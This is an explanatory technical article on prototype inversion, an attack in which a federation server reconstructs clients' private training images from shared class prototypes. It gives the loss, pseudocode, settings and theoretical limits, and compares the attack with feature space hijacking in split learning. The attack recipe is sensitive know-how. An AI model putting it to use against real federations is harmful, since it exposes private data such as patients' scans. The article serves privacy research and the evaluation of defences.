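# Reconstructing private training images from class prototypes shared in federated learning

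## What do clients upload in prototype-based federated learning, and who can attack it?

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that several parties, called clients, hold and will not share. Clients may be hospitals, banks or phones. Each client keeps its raw data and sends a central server something computed from it. In prototype-based federated learning, the client sends a class prototype for each class of image it holds. A prototype is a short list of numbers, usually an average over all the client's images of that class.

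Prototype inversion is an attack that tries to reconstruct images from prototypes, which early work presented as safe to share, arguing that nobody can undo an average. The attacker starts with an image of noise, runs it through the neural network the client used, and adjusts the pixels until the network's output matches the prototype. The result depends on what the client put into the prototype and how much the attacker knows about the network, and both vary considerably across existing designs.

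### From federated averaging to prototypes

The standard training procedure is federated averaging, or FedAvg. According to *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a report on attacks against federated fine-tuning, a round begins with the server broadcasting the current model, which each client trains for a few optimisation steps on its private data. The clients then return their changed models and the server averages them, giving more weight to clients with more data. The images never leave the clients, but the updates carry traces of them, and researchers have known since 2019 how to rebuild training images from these updates, an attack called gradient leakage.

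An image classifier has two parts. The larger part, the encoder, turns an image into a short vector called its embedding (many papers say "feature"), and the small final part uses that vector to choose a class. A typical embedding has 512 numbers, while a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Training pushes the encoder to give nearby vectors to images of the same class, so the average of those vectors can reasonably represent the class.

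Tan, Long and colleagues (2021), in *FedProto*, built a federated method on this. For client i and class j they define the prototype as the mean embedding:

pᵢⱼ = (1/nᵢⱼ) · Σ fᵢ(x), summed over client i's images x of class j

Here fᵢ is the client's encoder and nᵢⱼ is the class size, the number of images that go into the average. If the client has only one image of the class, the prototype is that image's embedding.

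A round of FedProto starts with each client computing a prototype for every class it holds and uploading the set. For each class, the server then takes the prototypes of all clients that have it and forms a global prototype, weighted by class size:

Pⱼ = Σᵢ nᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ / Σᵢ nᵢⱼ

A client with 30 pictures of dogs therefore counts three times as much as a client with 10. (The formula follows *Breaking the Prototype Bias Loop* (2026). Tan and colleagues print an extra division by the number of clients holding the class, which, taken literally, would shrink the global prototypes towards zero.) The server sends the global prototypes back, and each client trains on its own images to reduce

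classification loss + λ · Σⱼ d(pᵢⱼ, Pⱼ)

where d is a distance and λ sets the strength of the second term. The first term keeps the classifier working on the client's own data. The second pulls the client's embeddings of dogs towards the dog vector that the whole federation shares. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, accuracy rose sharply as λ went from 0 to 1 and fell again beyond that. The client then computes new prototypes with its changed encoder, and the next round begins. To classify a new image, it picks the class whose prototype lies nearest to the image's embedding.

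FedProto sends far less data than FedAvg. Tan and colleagues tested both with 20 clients, each holding about 100 images per class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, FedAvg transmitted 235 million numbers per round and FedProto transmitted 41,000. The FedProto figure is consistent with one 512-number vector per class, for about four classes at each client.

Prototypes also work when clients use different model architectures. A server cannot average the weights of two networks with different shapes, but it can average their embeddings if these have the same length. Tan and colleagues varied the width of the clients' networks slightly. In *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mixed convolutional networks with vision transformers, all producing embeddings of length 512. Clients also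 don't need to hold the same classes. If one has the digits 2, 3 and 4 and another has 4 and 5, they can cooperate on the 4.

Clients' data can also come from different domains. In DomainNet, a benchmark of 345 categories, the same object appears as a photograph, a painting or a quick doodle. If each client holds one style, their model updates point in different directions and the averaged model performs worse. MPFT, the method in *Enhancing Federated Domain Adaptation with Multi-Domain Prototype-Based Federated Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), avoids averaging across clients. Each client uploads its prototypes once, and the server trains a small add-on network, an adapter, on them as if they were a dataset. On 50 DomainNet categories, the version that uses class means as prototypes transferred 3.6 MB in total, against 144 MB for FedAvg, and trained in 1.9 seconds instead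 of 32 minutes.

Tan and colleagues gave privacy as a further reason, arguing that averaging is irreversible and that attackers cannot reconstruct raw data from prototypes without access to the local models. *Computation and Communication Efficient Federated Unlearning via On-server Gradient Conflict Mitigation* (2026) still presents prototypes as a compact and privacy-preserving form of knowledge. But the argument holds only if the client averages a fair number of images and the attacker lacks the encoder. Many later designs drop one of these conditions, and some drop both.

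### Some prototypes are single images

Researchers use the word "prototype" more loosely than the formula above suggests. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 486 medical-imaging studies, which they had to select by mechanism because the terminology was inconsistent. Some authors call the same thing an exemplar, a codebook or a memory bank.

For an attacker the differences matter, and MPFT shows most of them within one method. It offers clients three ways to make prototypes:

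- Mean sampling uploads one average embedding per class, as FedProto does.
- Cluster sampling groups the embeddings of a class with an algorithm such as k-means and uploads the cluster centres.
- Random sampling picks some of the embeddings at random and uploads them as they are.

With cluster or random sampling, the number of vectors a client uploads for a class is the sampling rate times the number of images in the class, rounded up. A client with 100 images of a class and a rate of 0.3 therefore sends 30 vectors. In cluster sampling, these are cluster centres that each average about three images, though an unusual image can end up in a cluster of its own. In random sampling, each vector is the embedding of a single private image, so an attacker has no averaging to undo.

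The more exposed options are also more accurate, which gives designers a reason to choose them. Zhang and colleagues tested the model on the 50 DomainNet categories. On the other clients' kinds of images, means reached 80.8% accuracy, clusters at a rate of 0.3 reached 82.0%, and random picks at the same rate reached 82.4%. The gap was wider on each client's own kind of image, where means reached 78.1% and both of the others reached 82.9%. Zhang and colleagues criticise an earlier method, FPL, for potential privacy leakage because its clients send all their embeddings to the server in the first phase, but random sampling at 0.3 still sends nearly a third of them.

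Even a prototype that is a true mean can average very few images. In *Federated Semi-Supervised Learning with Prototypical Networks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) designed ProtoFSSL for clients that have labels for only a small part of their data. Each client's prototypes average only its labelled images, so class sizes are small in this setting. *FedDP-PALD* (2026), which presents a method for generating synthetic medical data, warns that releasing a prototype may expose information about nearby observations when local class counts are small.

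Other designs do not upload what they call prototypes. In *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026), a prototype is an embedding stored with the network's raw class scores, and the client keeps it to rehearse old tasks. The client sends the server class means and counts, with noise added. Judging the exposure therefore requires checking which vectors leave the client and how many images each one represents.

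### Who sees the uploads

The obvious attacker is whoever runs the server. Security papers usually assume a semi-honest server, also called honest-but-curious. *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026), a paper on attacks against model updates, describes this as a server that orchestrates the training correctly but tries to invert what the clients send. Wang and colleagues add an outside eavesdropper who can read the uploads. Both attackers are passive, meaning they do not tamper with the training, so the clients have nothing to notice.

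The server receives the vectors sorted by client and class because it needs to know which ones to average or, in MPFT, which label to train on. In a federation of hospitals, the attacker may therefore know the hospital and the diagnosis before trying to reconstruct anything. The attacker often knows the class sizes too, since a weighted average requires them. In *FedPall* (2025), for instance, clients send their label proportions along with their prototypes. An attacker who knows the class sizes can first target the prototypes computed from only one or two images.

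Secure aggregation is a cryptographic technique that hides individual updates from the server. It would in principle work for FedProto, because the server needs only the average, but it does not work for MPFT, because the server trains on the separate vectors.

Other clients can also be attackers, though the papers discuss them less. FedProto sends clients only global prototypes, which makes each client's contribution harder to isolate, but if only one client holds a class, the global prototype is that client's own. In ProtoFSSL, the server picks "helper" clients from the previous round and sends their individual, unaveraged prototypes to every client in the current round, which uses them to guess labels for its unlabelled images.

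### What the attacker knows about the encoder

To invert a prototype, an attacker must run a synthetic image through an encoder. If that encoder is not the one that produced the prototype, the attacker is matching the wrong target. Three encoder arrangements are common, and they differ considerably in what they let the attacker do.

The simplest arrangement uses a frozen public encoder. In MPFT, the server sends every client the image encoder of CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and captions. Clients compute prototypes directly with this encoder, and the server trains the adapter later. The server therefore has the exact function that produced the prototypes, as does any outsider who knows which model the federation uses, because the weights are public. Tan and colleagues' condition that the attacker lacks the local model no longer holds. The current habit of starting from large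 pretrained models encourages this arrangement.

It is harder to say what an attacker knows when the encoder is frozen but clients train their own adapters. Wang and colleagues use a vision transformer with frozen public weights and insert a small adapter after each block, which each client trains on its private data. In most of the methods they test, clients exchange only prototypes, so a server that follows the protocol would know most of the encoder but not the adapters. Their simulated attacker, however, runs the synthetic image through a copy of the client's encoder, including the adapters. This is a sensible way to test a defence because it errs on the side of a strong attacker, but the results don't show how well a server without the adapters would do. In their algorithm, clients also upload their first prototypes before any local training, so an attacker who knows how the adapters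 were initialised has the exact encoder for that round.

Finally, the federation may train the encoder itself, in which case the server's knowledge of it depends on whether clients upload its weights. In ProtoFSSL, each client sends the server its updated weights and the prototypes it computed with them. The server therefore has the exact encoder for every client in every round, and can also attack the weight updates. In FedProto, the encoder never leaves the client, and this is the case Tan and colleagues' privacy argument fits best. However, their CIFAR-10 clients all began from a ResNet18, a common image network, pretrained on the public ImageNet collection. An attacker who knows this has the starting weights and lacks only what local training changed.

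### Two meanings of success

The literature often uses "reconstruction" for two kinds of successful attack on a prototype. In a feature match, the synthetic image's embedding lies close to the prototype. In image recovery, the synthetic image reproduces the content of a particular private image, such as one patient's scan. A generic image of the class does not count as recovery, because the attacker already knew the class. When the prototype is the mean of several images' embeddings, recovery means reproducing one of those images.

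An attacker can easily compute the feature match without seeing the private data, but only someone who has the original images can check whether the attack recovered them.

To evaluate their attack, Wang and colleagues measure the cosine similarity between the synthetic image's embedding and the prototype (1 means the vectors point the same way), a statistical distance between the embeddings of synthetic and real images of the class, and how often the nearest class prototype is the correct one. On Office-Caltech, a small set of object photographs, the attack on unprotected prototypes reached a cosine similarity of 0.9999 and matched the correct class every time. This is a nearly perfect feature match, but all three scores are computed from embeddings, and none compares a synthetic image directly with a private one.

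Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on MPFT and inspected the reconstructed images. They made each prototype from a single image, the easiest case for the attacker, and the original was not recognisable after a million optimisation steps. They took this as evidence that sharing prototypes is secure. The result covers only image recovery, for one attack on a handful of images, and is compatible with the 0.9999 figure.

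## How does the attacker turn a prototype into an image?

An attacker who has a prototype and the encoder that produced it adjusts a synthetic image some thousands of times, until the image's embedding nearly matches the prototype. The attacker cannot run the encoder backwards, because an embedding contains far too few numbers to determine every pixel.

### The objective

Wang and colleagues write the attack as a minimisation:

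L(x) = ‖φ(x) − p\*‖² + λ · TV(x)

Here x is the synthetic image, the only thing that changes during the attack. φ is the encoder, whose weights are frozen, and p\* is the prototype under attack. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between the image's embedding and the prototype across all 512 positions. This first term is zero only if the embedding equals the prototype.

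TV(x) is the total variation of the image, and λ sets how much it counts. A common version is

TV(x) = Σ |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)| + |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)|

summed over all pixel positions (i, j) and the three colour channels. A plain grey square has a total variation of zero, a photograph has a moderate one, and television static has a very high one. The attacker needs something like this because encoders respond to faint, fine-grained patterns that people barely notice. Minimising the first term alone usually produces an image that looks like coloured static. The penalty is the simplest form of image prior, meaning knowledge of real images that the attacker adds from outside, and a generative model can supply a far stronger one.

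φ has to cover every step the client uses to turn a picture into a vector, including the resizing, the colour scaling and the exact layer from which the client reads the embedding. A real attacker has to work out these steps, and the prototype sometimes helps. For example, the CLIP encoder that Zhang and colleagues use on DomainNet produces 768 numbers just before its last projection and 512 after it, so the attacker can tell from the length of an uploaded vector which of the two the client used.

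### The loop

The embedding of the initial noise is unrelated to the prototype, and the loss measures how far apart they are. To reduce the loss, the attacker needs to know whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower it, and by how much. Backpropagation computes this. It is normally used to adjust a network's weights during training, but here the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead.

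In a toy case, the image has two pixels, a and b, and the encoder outputs the single number a + 3b. The prototype is 2.0 and the guess is a = b = 0.4. The encoder outputs 1.6, so the loss (without the smoothness penalty) is 0.4² = 0.16. The gradient is 2 · (1.6 − 2.0) · 1 = −0.8 for a and 2 · (1.6 − 2.0) · 3 = −2.4 for b. Brightening either pixel lowers the loss, and b has three times the effect. Moving each pixel against its gradient with a step size of 0.02 gives a = 0.416 and b = 0.448. The encoder now outputs 1.76, and the loss falls to 0.058.

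For a real encoder the same calculation reads

∇L(x) = 2 · Jᵀ(φ(x) − p\*) + λ · ∇TV(x)

where J is a table of sensitivities, with one row for each of the 512 embedding positions and one column for each of the 150,528 pixel values. In the toy case J was just (1, 3). The real table would have 77 million entries, but backpropagation gets the product without ever writing the table out, at a cost comparable to running the encoder. Because the encoder is not linear, the sensitivities change as the image changes, and the attacker must recompute them at every step. The table has only 512 rows, so at any given step the prototype can push the image in at most 512 independent directions and the smoothness penalty settles the rest, which is one reason why a low loss need not mean image recovery.

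This is also why the attacker wants the encoder's weights, not just the ability to submit images and read their embeddings. Without the weights, the attacker would have to estimate the gradient by slightly changing one pixel value at a time, which takes about 150,000 runs of the encoder per step.

The whole attack fits in a few lines. The settings come from Wang and colleagues. Their description doesn't include the random start or keeping the best image so far, but both are common practice.

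```
given: prototype p, encoder φ with frozen weights
w ← random noise, one number per pixel and colour channel
best ← infinity;  stalled ← 0
repeat up to 10,000 times:
    x ← (tanh(w) + 1) / 2                 # pixel values between 0 and 1
    loss ← ‖φ(x) − p‖² + 0.001 · TV(x)
    if loss < best − 0.000001:
        best ← loss;  x_best ← x;  stalled ← 0
    else:
        stalled ← stalled + 1
    if stalled = 300: stop
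    g ← gradient of loss with respect to w
    w ← Adam update of w using g, learning rate 0.01
return x_best
```

### What the settings do

Adam is a standard optimiser that divides each number's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. In the toy case, a first Adam step with a learning rate of 0.01 would have moved both pixels by 0.01, although b's gradient was three times larger. This helps the attack because some pixels of a real image affect the embedding far more than others, and the less influential ones would hardly move with plain gradient steps.

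The tanh function keeps each pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), a limit the optimiser would not otherwise enforce. The attacker optimises an unrestricted number w for each pixel value and uses tanh to convert it. At w = 0 the pixel is mid-grey, at w = 2 it is at 0.98, and no value of w can take it past 1. The alternative is to optimise the pixels directly and cut off whatever leaves the range after each step. The drawback of tanh is that very dark and very bright pixels respond less to changes in w. At w = 2, a small change has about a fourteenth of the effect it has at w = 0.

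Together these two choices determine how fast pixels change. An Adam step moves w by roughly 0.01, which changes a mid-grey pixel by about 0.005, or a little over one of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image. Going from mid-grey to nearly white therefore takes around 200 steps. A limit of 10,000 steps is more than enough to cover that range, and steps after the first few hundred mostly make fine adjustments. Zhang and colleagues allowed a million steps.

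Early stopping ends the run when 300 steps in a row fail to lower the loss by more than a millionth. Since 300 steps are enough to change a pixel from grey to white, a loss that has barely fallen in that time has probably settled. The rule measures only the loss, not whether the image has begun to resemble anything.

The weight of 0.001 on total variation is the hardest setting to interpret, because its effect depends on whether the code sums or averages the differences between neighbouring pixels, and Wang and colleagues give no formula for the term. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 300,000 pairs of neighbours, and in random noise the average difference between neighbours is a third. If the code sums the differences, the starting penalty is about 0.001 × 100,000 = 100. This is in the same range as the first term, since two embeddings of length 10 at right angles have a squared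 distance of 200. If the code averages them, the starting penalty is 0.0003 and has almost no influence. Anyone who copies 0.001 into different code may therefore be running quite a different attack.

### Cosine distance and batches of targets

Some attackers may prefer to match only the direction of the prototype, using the cosine distance:

1 − φ(x) · p\* / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖p\*‖)

Cosine distance ignores the length of both vectors, which discards the equivalent of one of the prototype's 512 numbers. That can matter for some encoders, but many systems scale every embedding to length 1. The squared distance then equals exactly twice the cosine distance, so the same image minimizes both losses.

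The squared distance and the cosine distance behave slightly differently when the prototype is a mean, because the average of several unit-length vectors is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way. If the prototype has length 0.8 and every embedding has length 1, the squared distance can never fall below (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, however good the image. It reaches 0.04 when the image's embedding points in exactly the same direction as the prototype, and the cosine distance is then zero.

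Switching from squared distance to cosine distance also requires the attacker to tune λ again. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, while squared distance between long embeddings can run into the hundreds. If λ stays the same, the smoothness penalty dominates and the image comes out smoother and blander.

An attacker can target many prototypes at once by stacking one noise image per prototype and minimising the sum of the separate losses. If the encoder treats each image in a batch independently, as a vision transformer normally does, each image receives the same gradient as it would alone. The images are then linked only by a shared stopping rule, which keeps the whole batch running while any image is still improving. Batching makes the attack faster, which matters in tests like the one Wang and colleagues ran, where the attacker targets every client in every round. With up to ten classes, four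 clients and 20 rounds, that makes as many as 800 prototypes. Their batch size of 16 fits all ten of a client's prototypes in one run. Batching does not undo the averaging inside a prototype, because each synthetic image is still optimised to match the full mean.

### From visualisation to attack

The method began in 2015, when Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi published it as a way to find out how much of a picture survives in a neural network's internal representation. They recorded the numbers a photograph produced at some layer, then used gradient descent to search for an image that produced the same numbers. Their loss was the squared distance between the two sets of numbers divided by the squared length of the target, plus a penalty on extreme pixel values and a version of total variation. Leonid Rudin, Stanley Osher and Emad Fatemi had used total variation in 1992 to remove noise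 from images.

Mahendran and Vedaldi found that several layers of a classification network keep nearly photographic information about the input, but that reconstructions from deeper layers are less exact. Prototypes come from deep layers and typically have 512 numbers, compared with 4,096 in each of the top hidden layers of the network in that study.

In 2016, Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox trained a second network on many pairs of images and representations. It could then predict an image from a representation in one pass, without a new search for every target. It recovered colours and rough contours from the upper layers and, to some extent, even from the final class probabilities. Researchers still use both methods, which have different strengths and weaknesses for an attacker.

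In the early work, the researchers chose the photograph themselves, so they could judge the reconstruction by comparing it with the original, which an attacker cannot do.

### Why "feature space hijacking" is the wrong name

Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both call this attack "feature space hijacking", but *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) introduced that name for a different attack, on split learning. In split learning, a client and a server jointly train one neural network, with the client holding the first layers and the server holding the rest. For each batch of private images, the client sends the output of its layers to the server. The server finishes the computation and sends back a gradient, which the client uses to update its layers. The server therefore controls how the client's layers change, and the client has to trust that the gradient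 serves the task they agreed on.

A malicious server abuses that trust. It needs a collection of public images of the same general sort as the private ones, for instance faces if the clients train on faces, but the two collections need not overlap. It doesn't need to know the design of the client's layers, their weights or even the task. Pasquini and colleagues have the server train three networks of its own:

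- a pilot network, which turns images into vectors of the same size as the client's;
- a decoder, which turns the pilot's vectors back into images;
- a discriminator, which learns to tell the pilot's vectors from the client's.

The server trains the pilot and the decoder together on the public images, so that the decoder reconstructs each image from the pilot's output vector. Meanwhile, it discards the agreed task and sends the client gradients computed from the discriminator, which push the client's layers to produce vectors like the pilot's. After enough rounds, the client encodes its private images the way the pilot does, and the server uses the decoder to reconstruct those images from the client's vectors.

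In prototype inversion, the attacker already has the client's encoder and leaves it unchanged, whereas the hijacker doesn't know the encoder and makes up for that by reshaping it. The client receives exactly what an honest server would send, and the attacker can do all the work later on a separate machine. When Wang and colleagues write that the attack "actively reconstructs" client data, "actively" applies only to the optimisation.

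Wang and colleagues take the hijacking name from Zhang and colleagues, who cite *NoPeek-Infer* (Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues, 2021) for it. Neither paper cites Pasquini and colleagues. The abstract of *NoPeek-Infer* discusses "reconstruction attacks" on faces, not hijacking, and proposes a defence in which a network is trained so that its intermediate outputs have as little statistical dependence as possible on the input. Hijacking in the original sense is also impossible in that setting, because the owner trains the model in-house and splits it between parties only afterwards, for use, so a server cannot steer the training. *NoPeek* (2020), an earlier paper by nearly the same group, tests the defence with a reconstruction network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and their intermediate outputs, which is the approach of Dosovitskiy and Brox.

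Confusing prototype inversion with hijacking matters most to someone looking for a defence. Defences against hijacking can look for signs that the server is manipulating the training. The supplement to *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) describes one such check, GS, which computes a score meant to separate hijacking servers from honest ones and halts training if the score falls below a threshold. Such a check can't detect prototype inversion, because the server doesn't manipulate the training.

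When Zhang and colleagues report that MPFT withstands feature space hijacking, they mean that a passive attacker with the public encoder failed to recover the images. They did not test a server that cheats. In MPFT the server sends the clients the encoder, so it could send one altered to make its embeddings easy to invert, and a client would notice only by comparing the weights with the public release. A cheating server in FedProto has less control over the encoder. It can send back false global prototypes, and since each client trains its encoder to produce embeddings closer to them, the server gains some influence over how the clients represent their images.

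## Why can an image match the prototype without resembling the original?

Wang and colleagues obtained a nearly perfect feature match, while Zhang and colleagues obtained unrecognisable images. These results are compatible because a great many different images share each embedding, and the matching term in the loss does not favour the private one. This is true even when the prototype is the embedding of a single image, and averaging several embeddings makes reconstruction harder.

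### Counting pixels and equations

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. To match a 512-number embedding, the attacker has to satisfy 512 equations in 150,528 unknowns, which normally leaves 150,016 dimensions in which the image can vary without changing the embedding.

Comparing storage sizes leads to the same conclusion. The uncompressed image takes up 150,528 bytes, while the embedding takes up 2,048, at four bytes per number. There are therefore far fewer possible embeddings than possible images, and on average at least 2 to the power of 1,187,840 images share each embedding.

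Almost all of those images are random noise, so we can't tell from the count whether two photographs ever share an embedding. The count still matters to the attacker because gradient descent searches the space of all possible images, including noise.

Very different photographs can have nearly identical embeddings. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, used a large CLIP-type encoder with 1,024-number embeddings. They changed the pixels of one photograph, too slightly to notice, until its embedding nearly matched that of another. Pictures of a church, some golf carts and a strawberry all ended up with nearly the same embedding as a photograph of a boy holding a fish. The procedure also worked when it started from random images, and on several other vision transformers.

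### A four-pixel encoder

Suppose an encoder for four-pixel images has two outputs, the sum of pixels 1 and 2 and the sum of pixels 3 and 4. If the private image is (0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8), its embedding is (1, 1). A flat grey image, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), has the same embedding, and so does any other image in which both pairs sum to 1.

Suppose the attacker starts from black, (0, 0, 0, 0), and takes plain gradient steps of size 0.1 without a smoothness penalty. Both outputs are 0 instead of 1, so the gradient is 2 · (0 − 1) = −2 for every pixel, and each pixel rises to 0.2. The outputs are now 0.4, the gradient is −1.2, and each pixel rises to 0.32. The error shrinks by 40% per step, and the image approaches a uniform grey.

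If the attacker starts from (1, 0, 0, 0) instead, pixels 1 and 2 already sum to 1, so their gradient is zero and their values don't change. Pixels 3 and 4 rise to 0.5 each, giving (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5).

Both runs reach a loss of zero without recovering the private image. Pixels 1 and 2 always have the same gradient, so the difference between them stays at its starting value, which is 0 in one run and 1 in the other. The difference is 0.8 in the private image, but no output depends on it. Extra steps can't help, because the gradient vanishes once the embedding matches. This is probably part of why a million steps helped Zhang and colleagues so little.

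A smoothness penalty makes the result depend less on the starting point, but it doesn't lead to the private image. If the four pixels sit in a row, the private image has a total variation of 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.5 and flat grey has zero, so the penalty favours grey.

If we add a third output, pixel 1 minus pixel 2, its value for the private image is 0.8. Only 0.9 and 0.1 have a sum of 1 and a difference of 0.8, so the attacker recovers pixels 1 and 2 exactly from any starting image. Nothing changes for pixels 3 and 4.

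| Starting image | Result with two outputs | Result with three outputs |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1, 1, 0) |

The attack can therefore recover some features of the image exactly and leave others as they were at the starting point. An attacker who starts from noise keeps much of that noise, which is one reason the results look like static.

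An output can also depend on a feature too weakly to help the attacker. Suppose the third output is a thousandth of the difference, 0.0008. In principle it still determines pixels 1 and 2. But if the attacker starts from black, this output adds 0.00000064 to the loss, which is less than the minimum improvement of 0.000001 in Wang and colleagues' stopping rule. And if the client rounds its uploads to three decimals, 0.0008 becomes 0.001, and the attacker would infer a difference of 1 instead of 0.8.

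### Singular values and null directions

Deep encoders are not simple sums, but for very small changes to an image they behave almost as if they were. The table of sensitivities J, introduced above as part of the gradient, describes this behaviour. Its usual name is the Jacobian. It predicts how the embedding moves when the pixels change slightly:

φ(x + δ) ≈ φ(x) + J δ

The singular value decomposition of the Jacobian splits any pixel change into perpendicular patterns. Each pattern has a singular value, which is the distance the embedding moves per unit of change in that pattern. A Jacobian with 512 rows has at most 512 nonzero singular values, so at least 150,016 patterns are null directions. To a first approximation, changing the image along these directions leaves the embedding where it was.

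For the four-pixel encoder with two outputs, the patterns that change the output are brightening pixels 1 and 2 together and brightening pixels 3 and 4 together, each with a singular value of √2. The null directions are brightening pixel 1 while darkening pixel 2 by the same amount, and brightening pixel 3 while darkening pixel 4 by the same amount.

In the large encoder that Salman and colleagues studied, a few singular values were much larger than the rest. They estimated that the embedding changes about 10,000 times faster along the directions their matching procedure followed than along null directions. The attack can match an embedding while barely altering the picture because it moves along the few patterns that strongly affect the embedding, and those patterns rarely look like anything to a person.

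However, the Jacobian describes only a tiny neighbourhood of each image. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak et al., 2026) measured how far 1,000 ImageNet photographs could be changed in random directions before the Jacobian's prediction was off by more than 10% in size or direction. The median limit was 0.05 grey levels (the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary image) for CLIP and 0.31 for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions or labels. Just rounding pixel values to whole levels introduces an error of about 0.29.

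An attack with Wang and colleagues' settings moves a mid-grey pixel by more than one level in a single step. It still works because it recomputes the gradient at each step and needs little more than the right direction. Szymkowiak and colleagues similarly found that the direction was more reliable than the size of the change for ODIN, a method for detecting unusual images that takes one gradient step of 0.36 levels. The step changed ODIN's score in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, but typically by only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount.

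Null directions also stop being null as the change to the image grows. A random direction in pixel space consists almost entirely of null directions, but Szymkowiak and colleagues found that larger changes moved the embedding further than predicted. In CLIP the squared distance peaked at eight times the prediction. The set of images that share an embedding is therefore curved, and an attacker who moves in a straight line from one of them soon leaves it. This fits poorly with Salman and colleagues' description of large flat regions in which the image changes but the embedding does not. Their main result still holds, because they found the matching images by optimisation and did not rely on the regions being flat.

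### Invertibility Loss

The singular values suggest a way to estimate the risk without running an attack. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Risk to Resilience*, a paper from the USENIX Security conference, define the Invertibility Loss of a private image x as

InvLoss(x) = min over A of ‖A(F(x)) − x‖²

where F(x) is whatever the client sends, either a model update or an embedding, and A is the attacker's method for turning it back into an image. A low value means a high risk.

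Taken literally, the minimum is always zero, since A could be a function that outputs x whatever it receives. The idea becomes useful once Xu and colleagues restrict the attacker. They replace F with its Jacobian and give the attacker the best linear inverse, known as the pseudoinverse, built from the k patterns with the largest singular values. The error is then at most

Σ (vᵢ · x)² + C, summed over i from k + 1 to d

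Here vᵢ is the i-th pattern, vᵢ · x is the amount of that pattern in the private image, C is everything the linear approximation leaves out, and d is the smaller of the number of pixel values and the number of values sent.

For the four-pixel encoder with two outputs, the pseudoinverse turns the embedding (1, 1) into flat grey, the same image that gradient descent reached from black. The private image contains the null pattern "brighten 1 and darken 2" in the amount 0.8/√2 and the other null pattern in the amount −0.6/√2. The squares of these amounts, 0.32 and 0.18, add up to 0.5, which is exactly the squared distance between grey and the private image. But the formula gives a bound of zero for k = 2, because d is 2 and the sum is therefore empty (C is also zero, because this encoder is linear). The sum should run over all four patterns. For a 512-number embedding of a photograph, the formula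 as printed omits all 150,016 null directions.

The bound has two further limitations. It is an upper limit on the attacker's error, so it can show that a client's images are at risk, but not that they are safe. Also, C is small only where the linear approximation holds, which for CLIP means within a fraction of a grey level.

The practical product is a score called InvRE, between 0 and 1, where higher means easier to reconstruct:

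InvRE(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(β (Σₖ Pₖ τₖ − α)))

τₖ is the bound for an attacker who uses k patterns, and Pₖ is a weight that falls as k grows. Attackers who use many patterns get less weight because small singular values, or values close to one another, make the patterns hard to compute reliably. α is an average over datasets, and β is 5.

Xu and colleagues tested the score on embeddings in vertical federated learning, where each party holds different information about the same people and sends embeddings to a server for a joint prediction. The client ran the first one, two or three blocks of a ResNet-18 on 32-by-32-pixel images. The researchers tried to reconstruct the images with three attacks: plain matching, matching by cosine distance with a total variation penalty, and one that used a generative network.

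Across four datasets, with the client running only the first block, the correlation between an image's score and the attack's error on it lay between −0.41 and −0.78. Images with higher scores tended to have lower error, as predicted, but the score accounts for only about a sixth to three fifths of the variation between images. Xu and colleagues also grouped images by score and found correlations above 0.94 between the scores and structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images. Those correlations are high partly because averaging over a group removes the scatter. Reconstructions had no identifiable structure below a score of 0.15 and closely resembled the originals above 0.45. Images with smooth, simple textures had the lowest scores.

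In these tests, the attack with a generative network reconstructed undefended clients' images well, reaching a structural similarity after two ResNet blocks of 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.73 on STL-10, another set of object photographs. But early ResNet blocks produce a grid of values that still follows the layout of the image, rather than a single pooled vector, so these results are weak evidence of how well the same attacks would work on a prototype.

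### What no attacker can recover

A client would rather have a lower limit on the attacker's error. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, derive one that covers encoders without any added noise. Their attacker knows the encoder and also the distribution from which the private images come. The average squared error per pixel value is then at least

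(1/d) · Tr((Uᵀ S U)⁻¹)

where d is now the number of pixel values. U contains the directions that are null for every image, S measures how tightly the attacker's prior knowledge pins down each direction, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the matrix. The error is large when the encoder discards many directions that are also hard to guess.

If the four pixels vary independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, each has a variance of 0.04. Half of the directions are null, so the bound is 0.02. With a linear encoder and normally distributed pixels, the best possible guess reaches this bound exactly. That guess is the average image plus a pseudoinverse correction. Gradient descent arrives at the same image if it starts from the average, so in this idealised case no attack can do better than the plain attack with that starting point.

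Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, so an attacker with a good image prior can fill in much of what the encoder discards. If the pixels were independent, a 512-number embedding would leave the attacker with 99.7% of the original uncertainty.

The bound is also less useful for deep encoders, because it counts only directions that are null for all images, and a deep encoder's Jacobian changes from one image to the next. With 512 rows per Jacobian, 294 images with unrelated Jacobians could be enough to cover every direction. The bound would then drop to zero, even though each embedding alone leaves nearly all directions undetermined. Hwang and colleagues treat very weak directions as null to keep the bound useful. In their tests, the bound held with a cut-off of a ten-thousandth of the largest value, but real attacks broke it with a cut-off of a hundredth.

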